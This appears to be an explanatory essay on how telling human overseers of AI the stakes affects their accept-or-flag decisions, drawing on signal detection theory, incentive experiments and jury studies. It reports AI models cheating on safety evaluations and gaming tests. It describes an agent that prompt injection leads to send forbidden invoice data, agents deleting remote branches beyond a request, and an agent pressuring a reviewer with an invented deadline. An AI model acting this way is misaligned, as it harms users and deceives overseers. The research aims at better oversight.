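# How telling overseers the stakes affects their oversight of AI

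## Overseers, their errors and the ways of telling them the stakes

In human oversight of AI, people called overseers check what an AI system produces or does, and can accept, flag, correct or stop it. Their employers often tell them how serious a mistake would be, in training, in the task instructions or in a warning on the screen. Any such statement is a stakes briefing. The idea is that overseers who know what could go wrong will judge better, but few experiments have tested this directly.

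A company might ask an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email and files, to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. While doing this, the agent reads a vendor's note containing malicious instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks an employee for permission to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use email, the auditor is a permitted recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains data the company said not to send. The employee's screen might show only the request and two buttons, or it might also warn that a wrong approval could cause serious harm.

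The scenario, though not the extra line, comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 80 volunteers made 960 such decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. Reviewers given a plain prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 24% among other reviewers, who saw the company's restriction, the agent's earlier steps and a statement of what the action amounted to (here, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor). Unlike that statement, the line about serious harm gives no evidence about the file and would read the same above a harmless request. Any benefit from it must therefore come from changing how the reviewer approaches the decision.

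### Who does the checking

Raters label the outputs of AI models by deciding whether an answer is right or which of two answers is better, and developers train and test later models on those labels. Many raters work for an hourly wage, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) notes that such work often carries low personal stakes.

Safety evaluators judge whether a test result is valid. A model that passes a hard test may have found the answer online or attacked the software that scores it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it checked for such cheating attempted it in some test runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rates for the five models between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. The true rates may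 be higher, because the institute searched the transcripts with an AI monitor that can miss cases.

Operators approve or refuse an agent's actions while it works. Many of the faults they have to catch come from an agent doing more than anyone asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches", after which the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. Operators rarely refuse individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most prompts concern harmless commands. But the company also had a vendor hire 1,053 testers and swap one prompt in each session for a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic published this result in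 support of replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so people guarding their own work may do better. The company's usage data hints at this, since users reject 39% of plans when the agent presents a whole plan for approval.

Survey evidence supports this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. People outside software do not seem to do better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 such people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. In the group that could write standing rules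 in advance, 148 excessive actions went through, and participants themselves had approved 133 of them on the spot.

Professionals sign off on AI advice or AI-made decisions in their own field. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who reads a head scan on which software has marked a possible bleed. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses afterwards. Overseers may have very little time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), academics had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

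AI models now do some of this work too. Anthropic's automated check is a model that blocks or allows another model's actions, and companies use models to audit other models' reports and recommendations.

Faults are far more common in most experiments than at work. Half of the requests in the invoice study were unsafe, and 7 of Yan's 18 actions were excessive. By contrast, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible, and users presumably wanted most of those. A volunteer in a study meets a fault every few minutes, while an operator may work for days without meeting a serious one. A warning that improves the volunteer's judgement may therefore wear off before an operator needs it.

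### What counts as a good decision

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this standard, an overseer who reads for longer or feels more responsible has not improved unless the decisions improve.

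An overseer who flags a real fault scores a hit, and one who passes it commits a miss. Flagging something that is fine is a false alarm. Hits and false alarms need reporting together, since an employee who refuses every request catches every fault and brings the work to a halt. In the invoice study both went up as reviewers saw more:

| What the reviewer saw | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
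|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| The action's exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of every step | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied to checking AI outputs. The theory assumes that every case arouses some suspicion in the overseer, and that faulty cases arouse more on average than sound ones, though the two groups overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread within each group. The threshold (c) is the amount of suspicion at which the overseer flags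 a case. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. An overseer with a lower c needs less suspicion to flag a case.

Lowering the threshold brings more hits and more false alarms together. Only better sensitivity brings more hits at no cost in false alarms. The reviewers in the invoice study shifted on both: those with more information told bad requests from good ones better, and they were also quicker to refuse. (The d′ and c values pool the decisions of 20 people per row, so they are rough, and the gap between the last two rows could be chance.)

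A single accuracy score does not show this distinction. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI models audit restaurant recommendations, some sound and some with a planted error. They varied the level of detail in the account of how each recommendation had been checked, and whether each customer review shown as evidence was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. The models caught over 99% of the errors however detailed the account was. But in the most susceptible model, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. That model became more suspicious when it was already catching nearly every error, so the added suspicion could hardly improve detection. Labelling the reviews cut such false alarms sharply but did not eliminate them.

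A stakes briefing can immediately lower an overseer's threshold for refusing, because anyone can decide to refuse more often. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common faults are. Sensitivity is harder to improve because the briefing supplies no evidence. It can help only if the overseer then gathers some, for instance by opening the file and tracing where its rows came from. Faas and colleagues cite an analysis by Sterz and colleagues that says an effective overseer needs four things: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. Telling someone the stakes mainly affects the intention, so even a highly motivated operator still has to guess if the screen shows only a cryptic command.

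### Leaning on the machine's answer

When an AI system gives advice and a person makes the decision, researchers call the person's errors overreliance (accepting wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct advice). If the person's task is to check the advice, overreliance is a miss and underreliance is a false alarm.

Studies measure these errors in two ways, which can give different results. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, measures overreliance as the share of wrong final decisions among all cases where the AI was wrong. This includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. A stricter method records the person's own answer before showing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method and defines overreliance as dropping a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and incorrect self-reliance as keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice.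 The method leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because reliance can't be measured in them.

Automation bias, one cause of overreliance, occurs when people use a machine's cues as a shortcut in place of their own search for information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes this standard definition from Mosier and colleagues. The bias leads to commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which they overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes omission errors as failing to act because the automation remains silent.

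Even specialists can make many commission errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers grounds for trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Omission errors are easier to build into a procedure without noticing. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case of cheating that its transcript-review tool found, and acknowledged that the tool might have missed others. People who see only what a tool has flagged can remove its false alarms but cannot catch what it missed.

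### Four things that studies call "stakes"

Researchers can raise the stakes by describing how severe an error would be. Johnson told one group of participants that the disease they were diagnosing was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and told the other group that the disease was mild.

A researcher can also put the overseer's money at risk. Haduong and Smith paid people 50 cents for each hotel review they correctly judged genuine or fake, and in one condition also took away 80 cents for each mistake.

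A third method is to make overseers answer for their decisions to a supervisor, a court or an experimenter who will ask for reasons. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who said they would accept less AI autonomy on tasks where they were responsible for the outcome.

Finally, the overseer can learn who will bear the consequences. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), 810 participants sorted facts about food from myths. To raise the stakes, the researchers asked them to imagine that the results would go into a pamphlet for other people.

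These methods give an overseer different reasons to act. Descriptions of severity usually focus on the patient whose disease went unnoticed and seldom on the healthy one who had unnecessary surgery, so they push overseers towards flagging. Haduong and Smith's penalty was the same for either kind of mistake, which gave participants a reason to try harder but no reason to prefer one answer over the other. Accountability gives overseers a reason to choose the decision that is easiest to defend, which may not be the one most likely to be right. Concern for the people affected could push either way, depending on whether the overseer pictures the victim of a miss or of a false alarm. So a finding that bonuses increase effort is weak evidence about what a warning label will do. Many studies also combine methods. Johnson's high-stakes group got the alarming description, an on-screen warning, a bonus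 three times as large and a stricter accuracy target, so no analysis can separate their effects.

Telling people the stakes is also different from changing them. The real stakes of an agent's action can jump without the overseer learning of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) documents one reason, which is that approval prompts tend to show a command and not its effect on the user's files. Experiments usually change what participants are told while the real stakes stay the same. Johnson's patients were computer-drawn creatures made of blocks, and every participant received the full bonus. A message about stakes also doesn't always change what people believe. Both of Johnson's groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so the alarming version had little room to make it feel more important.

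Comparing high-stakes and low-stakes workplaces would not show how telling overseers the stakes affects their oversight, because workplaces such as hospitals and content-rating firms also differ in training, time and staff. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than developers who did not. Knowing the danger probably did not make them careless, since heavy users of agents may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without close review. To isolate the effect of a briefing on the stakes, a researcher has to brief overseers chosen at random and compare them with unbriefed overseers doing the same task.

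Suppose the employee with the invoice file reads the warning and believes it. The hope is that the employee will take more care, opening the file, finding the raw rows and refusing, but approving a harmless request after the same check. Refusing both requests unread would only show a lower threshold for refusing. The warning might instead make the employee anxious, which could distract them from the evidence and lead them to defer to whoever sounds most certain, possibly the AI system. It might also make the employee easier to manipulate, because a person who believes the outcome matters a great deal is easily swayed by claims about it. An agent could write, for example, that the company will miss a legal deadline unless the file goes out tonight. Anthropic's engineers guarded against this kind of persuasion by hiding the agent's own messages from their automated check.

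## How stakes should change the decision threshold and the amount of checking

Whether the employee should let the invoice file go out depends on how likely a fault is and on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of a fault given everything the overseer has seen, C_M the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. Passing the case costs p × C_M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FA. An ideal overseer flags when passing would cost more, which happens when:

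p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If approving a bad request does 9 times as much harm as refusing a good one, the employee should refuse whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. If it does 99 times as much harm, the cut-off falls to 1%.

Criminal law, by contrast, sets a high threshold. The jurist William Blackstone held that acquitting ten guilty people is better than convicting one innocent person. If a wrongful conviction (a false alarm) is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, jurors should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* gives the usual threshold as 90%.

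Most overseers have only an impression of how suspicious a case looks, not a probability. Signal detection theory therefore states the rule as a likelihood ratio: how many times more often faulty cases give that impression than sound ones do. The ideal overseer flags when the ratio exceeds β:

β = [P(sound) / P(faulty)] × [C_FA / C_M]

P(sound) and P(faulty) are the shares of sound and faulty cases among those the overseer reviews. The best threshold c is the natural logarithm of β divided by d′, as *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments* (Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues, 2020) explains. A c of zero is halfway between the average suspicion that sound cases arouse and the average that faulty ones arouse.

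Half the requests in the invoice study were unsafe, so the best c was zero if refusing a good request and approving an unsafe one were equally bad. Reviewers who saw only a short description had a c of 0.75. They behaved as if refusing a good request were about 2.6 times as bad as approving an unsafe one, or as if they expected only 28% of requests to be unsafe.

People often neglect how common a problem is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Under the rule, a positive result is worth following up only if missing a cancer is at least 12 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up.

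### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the overseer's d′ is 1.5, about the same as that of reviewers in the invoice study. The table gives the ideal threshold for three sets of costs.

| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Flag if the chance of harm is above | β | Harmful actions caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 5.4 | about 7 | about 29 |
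| 99 | 1 | 1% | 0.49 | about 18 | about 380 |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 5.4 | about 7 | about 29 |

When a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal overseer lets 13 of the 20 harmful actions through. Harmful actions are so rare that catching one more would add over nine false alarms, which would outweigh the benefit. When a miss is 99 times as bad, the extra false alarms are worth accepting, and the overseer flags about 400 actions to catch 18 harmful ones. The overseer's ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones is the same in every row (d′ = 1.5).

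Keeping the old threshold when the stakes rise can more than double the total loss. If a miss goes from 9 times as bad as a false alarm to 99 times as bad, and the overseer doesn't adjust the threshold, the total loss over the thousand actions is about 1,310, counting one false alarm as 1. At the new ideal threshold, it is about 600.

Both costs in the last row are ten times those in the first, but the threshold is the same. So a briefing that makes the whole job sound ten times more serious gives an overseer a reason to find out more before deciding, but no reason to flag more often.

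### What one more check is worth

The value of a check is the expected cost of deciding now minus the expected cost of deciding after the check. Suppose a request seems to have a 5% chance of being faulty, a false alarm costs $10, and a miss costs $90. Approving the request costs $4.50 on average (5% of $90) and refusing it costs $9.50 (95% of $10), so an employee who has to decide now should approve it.

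The employee could also open the attachment. Suppose this reveals signs of trouble in 80% of faulty requests and 10% of sound ones. If the signs appear, the chance of a fault rises to about 30% and the employee should refuse. If they don't, it falls to about 1% and the employee should approve. This plan has a 1% chance of a miss, which adds $0.90 to the expected cost, and a 9.5% chance of a false alarm, which adds $0.95. The expected cost falls from $4.50 to $1.85, so the check is worth $2.65.

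If opening and reading the attachment takes $5 worth of working time, the employee shouldn't check it. But if both mistakes become ten times as costly, the same check is worth $26.50, so the employee should do it, although the cut-off for refusing is still 10%.

Higher stakes don't make every check worthwhile, though. If the request had started with a 0.5% chance of being faulty, signs of trouble in the attachment would have raised that only to about 4%. The employee would approve the request regardless of what the attachment contained, so opening it would be worth nothing even if both costs rose a thousandfold, and only a more revealing check could help.

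A briefing that mentions only misses can also make checking pointless. Suppose it convinces the employee that a miss would cost $990, while a false alarm still costs $10, so the cut-off drops to 1%. Even a clean attachment leaves a 1.2% chance of a fault, so the employee should refuse without opening it. The less a false alarm seems to matter, the closer the ideal policy comes to refusing everything. A briefing that mentions only the cost of delays favours approving requests unread.

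If misses really are 99 times as harmful as needless refusals, the lower threshold is correct and the extra refusals are justified. A one-sided briefing does harm when it misleads overseers about this ratio. To set a sensible threshold, they need to know roughly how harmful the two mistakes are relative to each other and how common faults are. They also need to know that both mistakes matter, so that they see why checking is worth their time.

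### How far people move their thresholds

People usually move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Much of the evidence comes from memory experiments, in which participants study a list of items and later say whether each test item was on it. *Not All People Are Cut Out for Strategic Criterion Shifting* (Miller and Kantner, 2020) reviews three ways of moving the threshold: telling participants what share of the test items they studied, paying more for one answer than the other, and warning them to avoid one kind of error. All three can reliably move thresholds without changing how well people tell studied items from new ones.

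Locke and colleagues measured how far people shift their decision thresholds when the rewards or the frequencies of the possible answers change. Ten people, including three of the paper's co-authors, judged whether a briefly flashed pattern tilted left or right, in seven sessions of 700 trials. In some sessions a correct answer earned four points for one direction and two for the other, and in some, one direction was three times as common. The researchers told participants the points and frequencies at the start and again every 50 trials, but eight of the ten still moved their thresholds too little in response to both. Five of the eight fell further short on points than on frequencies, and one did the reverse, but the average difference across the group could be due to chance.

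One explanation is that people respond to how much they seem to gain from a change, rather than working out the best threshold. In *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, Ackermann and Landy (2015) first used a series of gambles to measure how each participant valued money and probabilities. Participants then looked for a faint target in one of two places, each with its own reward and probability. Those who stood to gain more, by their own valuation, from a small move away from the neutral threshold tended to move further.

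*Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* (Kantner, Vettel and Miller, 2015) reports the closest parallel to a stakes briefing. Students studied pictures of 70 "suspicious" people and then, on a simulated security patrol, picked them out from innocent strangers. In some blocks, students were told that missing a suspicious person was dangerous and stopping an innocent one was a minor inconvenience. In others, they were told that anyone flagged would be hunted down and probably injured, so flagging an innocent person was the error to avoid.

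The computer-drawn people looked so alike that participants could barely tell them apart. The best policy was therefore to flag almost everyone in the blocks where misses were dangerous and almost no one in the others. Participants still often made the errors the instructions warned against. Offering money worked no better than the story, and telling participants after each trial whether they were right helped only moderately. In a further experiment, some participants never saw the suspicious people, supposedly because of a malfunction, and had only the instructions to guide them. Most still didn't simply follow them. Kantner and colleagues conclude that people would rather use even worthless evidence than follow a blanket rule.

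People vary widely around these averages. Miller and Kantner describe a study by Aminoff and colleagues in which 95 participants took memory tests, knowing whether 30% or 70% of the items were old. Some shifted their decision threshold a great deal, and many didn't shift it at all. Those who shifted most on words also tended to shift most on faces (a correlation of .58). Neither intelligence nor working memory predicted who would shift. One participant with a poor memory made fewer errors than another with a much better memory, because only the first adjusted the threshold. The same warning may therefore leave two equally able overseers with very different thresholds.

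This may be due more to unwillingness than inability. In an experiment by Mickes and colleagues, which Miller and Kantner also describe, people watched a staged crime on video and then tried to pick the culprit from a line-up. Those who chose freely and afterwards rated themselves 100% confident were almost never wrong. Other participants were told to choose someone only if they were 100% certain, and they picked innocent people much more often. People could evidently tell which of their own choices were likely to be right, but many didn't apply that standard when told to.

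An organisation might therefore do better to ask overseers how confident they are and apply the cut-off itself. But stakes can distort confidence too. Some of Locke and colleagues' participants reported high confidence more readily for the answer that paid more, though a higher reward doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. An overseer who hears that misses are disastrous may become too confident that flagged cases are faulty.

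Shifting the threshold too little is still much better than not shifting it. In the worked example, suppose the cost of a miss rises from 9 to 99 and the overseer moves only halfway to the new ideal threshold. The overseer then catches about 13 harmful actions with about 137 false alarms, and gets about 70% of the possible saving. When a briefing exaggerates the danger, shifting too little even limits the damage.

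Participants in these experiments could not open a file or look again. The pattern disappeared after 70 milliseconds, and the study list was gone by the time of the test. Participants could respond to the instructions in almost no way other than moving their threshold, so the results are little evidence of whether a warning makes people check more.

### Severe penalties and readiness to convict

Jurors, too, have to decide on the evidence they get. A harsher penalty makes a wrongful conviction worse, so under the rule jurors should demand stronger proof and convict less often. Real trials show some sign of this. *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (American Economic Association, 2018) reports that Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson found that the severity of punishment can influence jury decisions. The article suggests that harsh penalties such as execution could make sympathetic jurors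 less eager to convict.

Severe penalties reduced guilty verdicts in some experiments with mock jurors but not in others, even when sentences ranged from a few years in prison to life. One possible reason for the lack of effect is that severe penalties usually go with serious crimes, and freeing a murderer is worse than freeing a thief. Under the rule, the threshold should not move if wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both seem worse by the same factor. A mock trial is also hypothetical, and jurors who know that nobody will go to prison may not worry about convicting an innocent person.

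People who differ in how bad they think each kind of error is may also interpret the evidence differently. *Death Penalty Attitudes and Conviction Proneness* compared people eligible to serve on US death-penalty juries with people whom courts would exclude because they oppose the penalty. The eligible group expressed less regret about hypothetical wrongful convictions and more about wrongful acquittals, which suggests a lower threshold for convicting. But they also interpreted the same testimony more favourably to the prosecution. The groups already differed in their attitudes, so the comparison can't show what a briefing would do. It does show that the measure c is ambiguous, because an overseer who finds every case a little more suspicious gets the same c as one who needs less suspicion before flagging.

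### Whether people want more evidence when more is at stake

Philosophers have tested whether knowing something depends partly on what would happen if the person were wrong, a question closer to how much to check. Some argue that it does. Others hold that it depends only on matters bearing on the truth, such as the quality of the evidence. Both sides have used experiments on how ordinary people use the word "know".

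Ángel Pinillos told participants about Peter, a student checking an English paper for typos, and asked how many times Peter had to proofread it before he knew there were none. The median answer was two when typos hardly mattered and five when they mattered a great deal.

In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Rose, Machery and colleagues found that the stakes had almost no effect on whether people accepted a claim to know something when the evidence was fixed. They gave 4,504 people in 15 countries a story about Bob, who sees a long queue at the bank on a Friday and decides to return on Saturday. Bob says he knows the bank will be open because it was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. In one version the deposit isn't urgent, and in the other a late deposit would leave Bob and his wife in a very bad situation. Among the 3,530 people who correctly recalled how much the deposit mattered, 85%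 accepted Bob's claim in the low-stakes version and 82% in the high-stakes one.

Rose and colleagues also dispute what Pinillos measured. They cite work by Buckwalter and Schaffer, who found the same effect after replacing "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes". On this view, the stakes change how people understand "has to", because Peter ought to proofread more often when typos matter, whatever he knows. The objection is serious for a theory of knowledge but matters much less for oversight, because a stakes briefing is meant to change what overseers think they have to do before they approve something.

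Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019), in *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism*, asked both kinds of question about the same stories. In one story, Elaine makes a vaccine by following a checklist, and an error would harm trial volunteers. The harm had four levels, from one person with mild cold symptoms to 100 people dying in agony. Participants agreed just as strongly at every level that Elaine knew she was making the vaccine correctly. A separate group was asked how many times she needed to consult the checklist before she knew. Their answers rose with the harm but levelled off once 15 lives were at stake. This may be sensible, because rereading the same list soon stops revealing anything new, and a check that can't change the decision doesn't help, however high the stakes.

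A newer method comes closer to the situation of an overseer who has already formed a view and then learns the stakes. In *The Stakes Effect*, Shurakov (2025) had participants imagine saying that they knew the bank would be open and then getting a phone call from their partner. When the call was about dinner and watering the plants, 7% took back the claim. When the partner said that a late deposit would be a disaster, 53% did, though they had learned nothing new about opening hours. When the call gave them evidence that the bank might be closed, 95% did. A second experiment kept only people who had themselves chosen to claim knowledge, and 43% still withdrew the claim when the stakes rose, compared with 6% after the neutral call. Some participants may have taken the question of whether they stood by the claim, asked right after an alarming call, as a hint that they shouldn't.

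So raising the stakes can make people withdraw a claim and call for more checks, even when it barely changes how they rate someone else's evidence. These answers all concern imaginary situations, in which an extra check takes the participant no time or effort. Someone who says that Elaine should read her list five times might not check that often themselves at the end of a shift.

### How equal accuracy can hide a different threshold

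Overseers with very different thresholds can be equally accurate. Suppose two overseers with a d′ of 1.5 each review 100 cases, half of them faulty. A reluctant overseer with a c of 0.5 misses about 20 faults and raises about 5 false alarms. An eager overseer with a c of −0.5 misses about 5 faults and raises about 20 false alarms. Both are right about 75% of the time. But if a miss is 9 times as harmful as a false alarm, the reluctant overseer's mistakes do nearly three times as much harm.

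Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a hidden shift of this kind in an experiment on AI advice. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present in each set. Some people worked alone, some received yes-or-no recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time, and some received AI help in exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their c was about 0.2 to 0.3 lower than for people working alone, depending on whether explanations or other tools came with the recommendation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those working alone. They took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those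 who got only a recommendation.

Benk and Miller treat the lower threshold as a bias, but the experiment did not specify how bad each of the two errors would be, so we can't tell whether the lower threshold was worse. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but not a different threshold, so expertise may not protect overseers from such shifts.

Screen design can therefore shift an overseer's decision threshold without mentioning stakes, and it could cancel or add to the effect of a stakes briefing. A study that tests such a briefing and reports only accuracy could find no effect even if the briefing had replaced most misses with an equal number of false alarms.

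## Whether people who try harder judge better

A warning about serious harm might also make an overseer work harder. For this to improve the decision about the invoice file, the employee has to believe the warning, care about the harm and check more as a result, such as by opening the attachment. The employee then has to recognise that the attachment shouldn't contain raw invoice rows. Extra care helps an employee who would otherwise approve the file unread, but not one who reads the rows and sees nothing wrong.

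Researchers have mostly studied effort by paying people for correct answers. Money is a different motive from concern about harm, but it is easy to vary and can be very strong. If the chance to earn a month's income barely improves people's judgement on a task, telling them the stakes probably won't improve it by making them try harder.

### A month's income for a correct answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi, where a research budget could cover a bonus larger than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 Kenyan shillings. Each student answered two questions of one type for a flat fee, then two of another type for a bonus. They earned the bonus if they got a randomly chosen one of those two right. The researchers randomly assigned each session a bonus of either 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about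 $130).

The questions came from four standard tests of biased reasoning. One uses a version of the earlier mammogram example, in which people tend to overestimate the chance of cancer because they neglect the base rate (how common the disease is). In the Wason selection task, students see four cards showing 3, 8, green and brown, and choose which to turn over to test the claim that every even-numbered card is green on the other side. The right choice is the 8 and the brown card, but many people pick the green one, which can't disprove the claim.

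The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball seems to cost 10 but costs 5. The fourth test measures anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Students first said whether light takes more or fewer minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter than a number derived from their phone number and year of birth, then estimated the time.

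The base-rate and card questions each had an abstract version and an everyday version. In the everyday card question, for example, participants had to choose which drinkers in a bar to check for underage drinking.

| Test | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus | Upper limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +10 points | 18 points |
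| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | −3 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, everyday | 52% | 25% | +8 points | 18 points |
| Cards, abstract | 30% | 19% | −5 points | 3 points |
| Cards, everyday | 28% | 59% | +3 points | 14 points |

Students took 39% longer overall with the large bonus than with the small one, but their improvement was statistically reliable only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the anchoring test, raising the irrelevant number by 10 raised estimates by about 5 with either bonus. Even with $130 at stake, error rates ranged from about 40% to 90%, depending on the test.

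The last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, and gains larger than that would fit the data poorly. This rules out any gain worth having on the abstract questions, but the gain on the everyday versions could be as large as the one on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The true limits may be somewhat wider, because the researchers assigned bonuses to whole sessions but calculated the intervals as if they had assigned them student by student.

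These results would have surprised many specialists. Enke and colleagues showed 68 people (45 researchers and 23 Harvard students) how participants performed without a bonus and asked them to predict performance with a small and a large bonus, offering $100 for the best set of predictions. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. More than half of their predictions fell outside the 95% confidence interval around the actual result, and 90% of those were too high. If people who know such experiments overestimate how much motivation helps, managers who write warnings for overseers may do so too.

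### Why the extra time didn't help

Enke and colleagues argue that most of the students didn't know the right way to look at the problem, and that trying harder doesn't easily fix this. The one clear improvement fits this reading. A student who checks the tempting answer about the bat and ball finds that a 10-shilling ball means a 110-shilling bat, for a total of 120 instead of the 110 in the question. But a student who thinks a positive mammogram means an 80% chance of cancer can reread the question repeatedly without noticing anything wrong.

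They also point out that, among students offered the same bonus, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. The large bonus led students to spend about 72 extra seconds, which at that rate would raise accuracy by only about one point. This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one because people may spend longest on the questions they find hardest, which would hide some of the benefit of taking more time.

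Students' confidence hardly rose with the larger bonus, which could mean they knew the extra thinking had not helped. Enke and colleagues acknowledge that students may instead have thought they were already right, since they rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 7 on the card questions. An overseer who feels sure that a request is harmless likewise sees little point in checking it, even when the stakes are high.

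Changing the wording of the questions affected students' scores much more than multiplying the bonus by a hundred did. Across all the payment levels, students got 14% of the abstract card questions right and 57% of the everyday ones, although the logic was the same. For the base-rate questions, the figures were 11% and 26%.

The students could think for as long as they needed, but they couldn't gather more information. An overseer often can, by opening a file, running code or asking a colleague. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about the effect of thinking harder about the same facts, but much weaker evidence about the effect of looking for new ones.

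### Effort-limited and skill-limited tasks

In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) review 74 studies that varied how much people earned for doing well, and explain why effort helps with some tasks and not others. The most common result was no change in average performance. Paying something instead of nothing made a difference more often than raising an existing payment did. The sample included studies they happened to know, and they describe their review as closer to an informed essay than a systematic count.

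They borrow their explanation from the economics of production, in which output depends on labour and capital. Here labour is mental effort, and capital is the knowledge and technique a person brings. A task is effort-limited when people have the skill to do it well but don't apply themselves fully, and skill-limited when they would fail even if they tried their hardest. The same task can be effort-limited for one person and skill-limited for another. For example, an experienced programmer may miss a security hole by rushing, while a beginner may miss it even after an hour of careful reading.

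In a study by Awasthi and Pratt, paying people for correct judgements mainly helped those who already had the relevant ability. Payment raised the time people spent from 4.2 to 5.7 minutes but cut the share who made errors only from 46% to 41%. Among people who scored high on a test of perceptual differentiation (roughly, the ability to pick out what matters from a cluttered whole), the share fell from 44% to 21%.

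Small differences between tasks can also affect whether trying harder helps. Libby and Lipe had people study 28 checks that a company might use to prevent accounting errors. Some then had to recall the checks, and others had to recognise them on a longer list. People paid for each correct item worked about three minutes longer than people paid a flat fee. They recalled more items (12.0 compared with 9.8) but recognised hardly any more (16.3 compared with 15.8). Working out what an agent's report has left out is something like the recall task, so extra effort may help an overseer more there than in ticking off items on a checklist.

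Effort also can't help much when people already do nearly as well as they can. In one experiment, people heard four digits and repeated them back, adding 0 or 1 to each. Higher pay made their pupils widen, a sign that they were working harder, but they did not improve on the 88% they got right for low pay.

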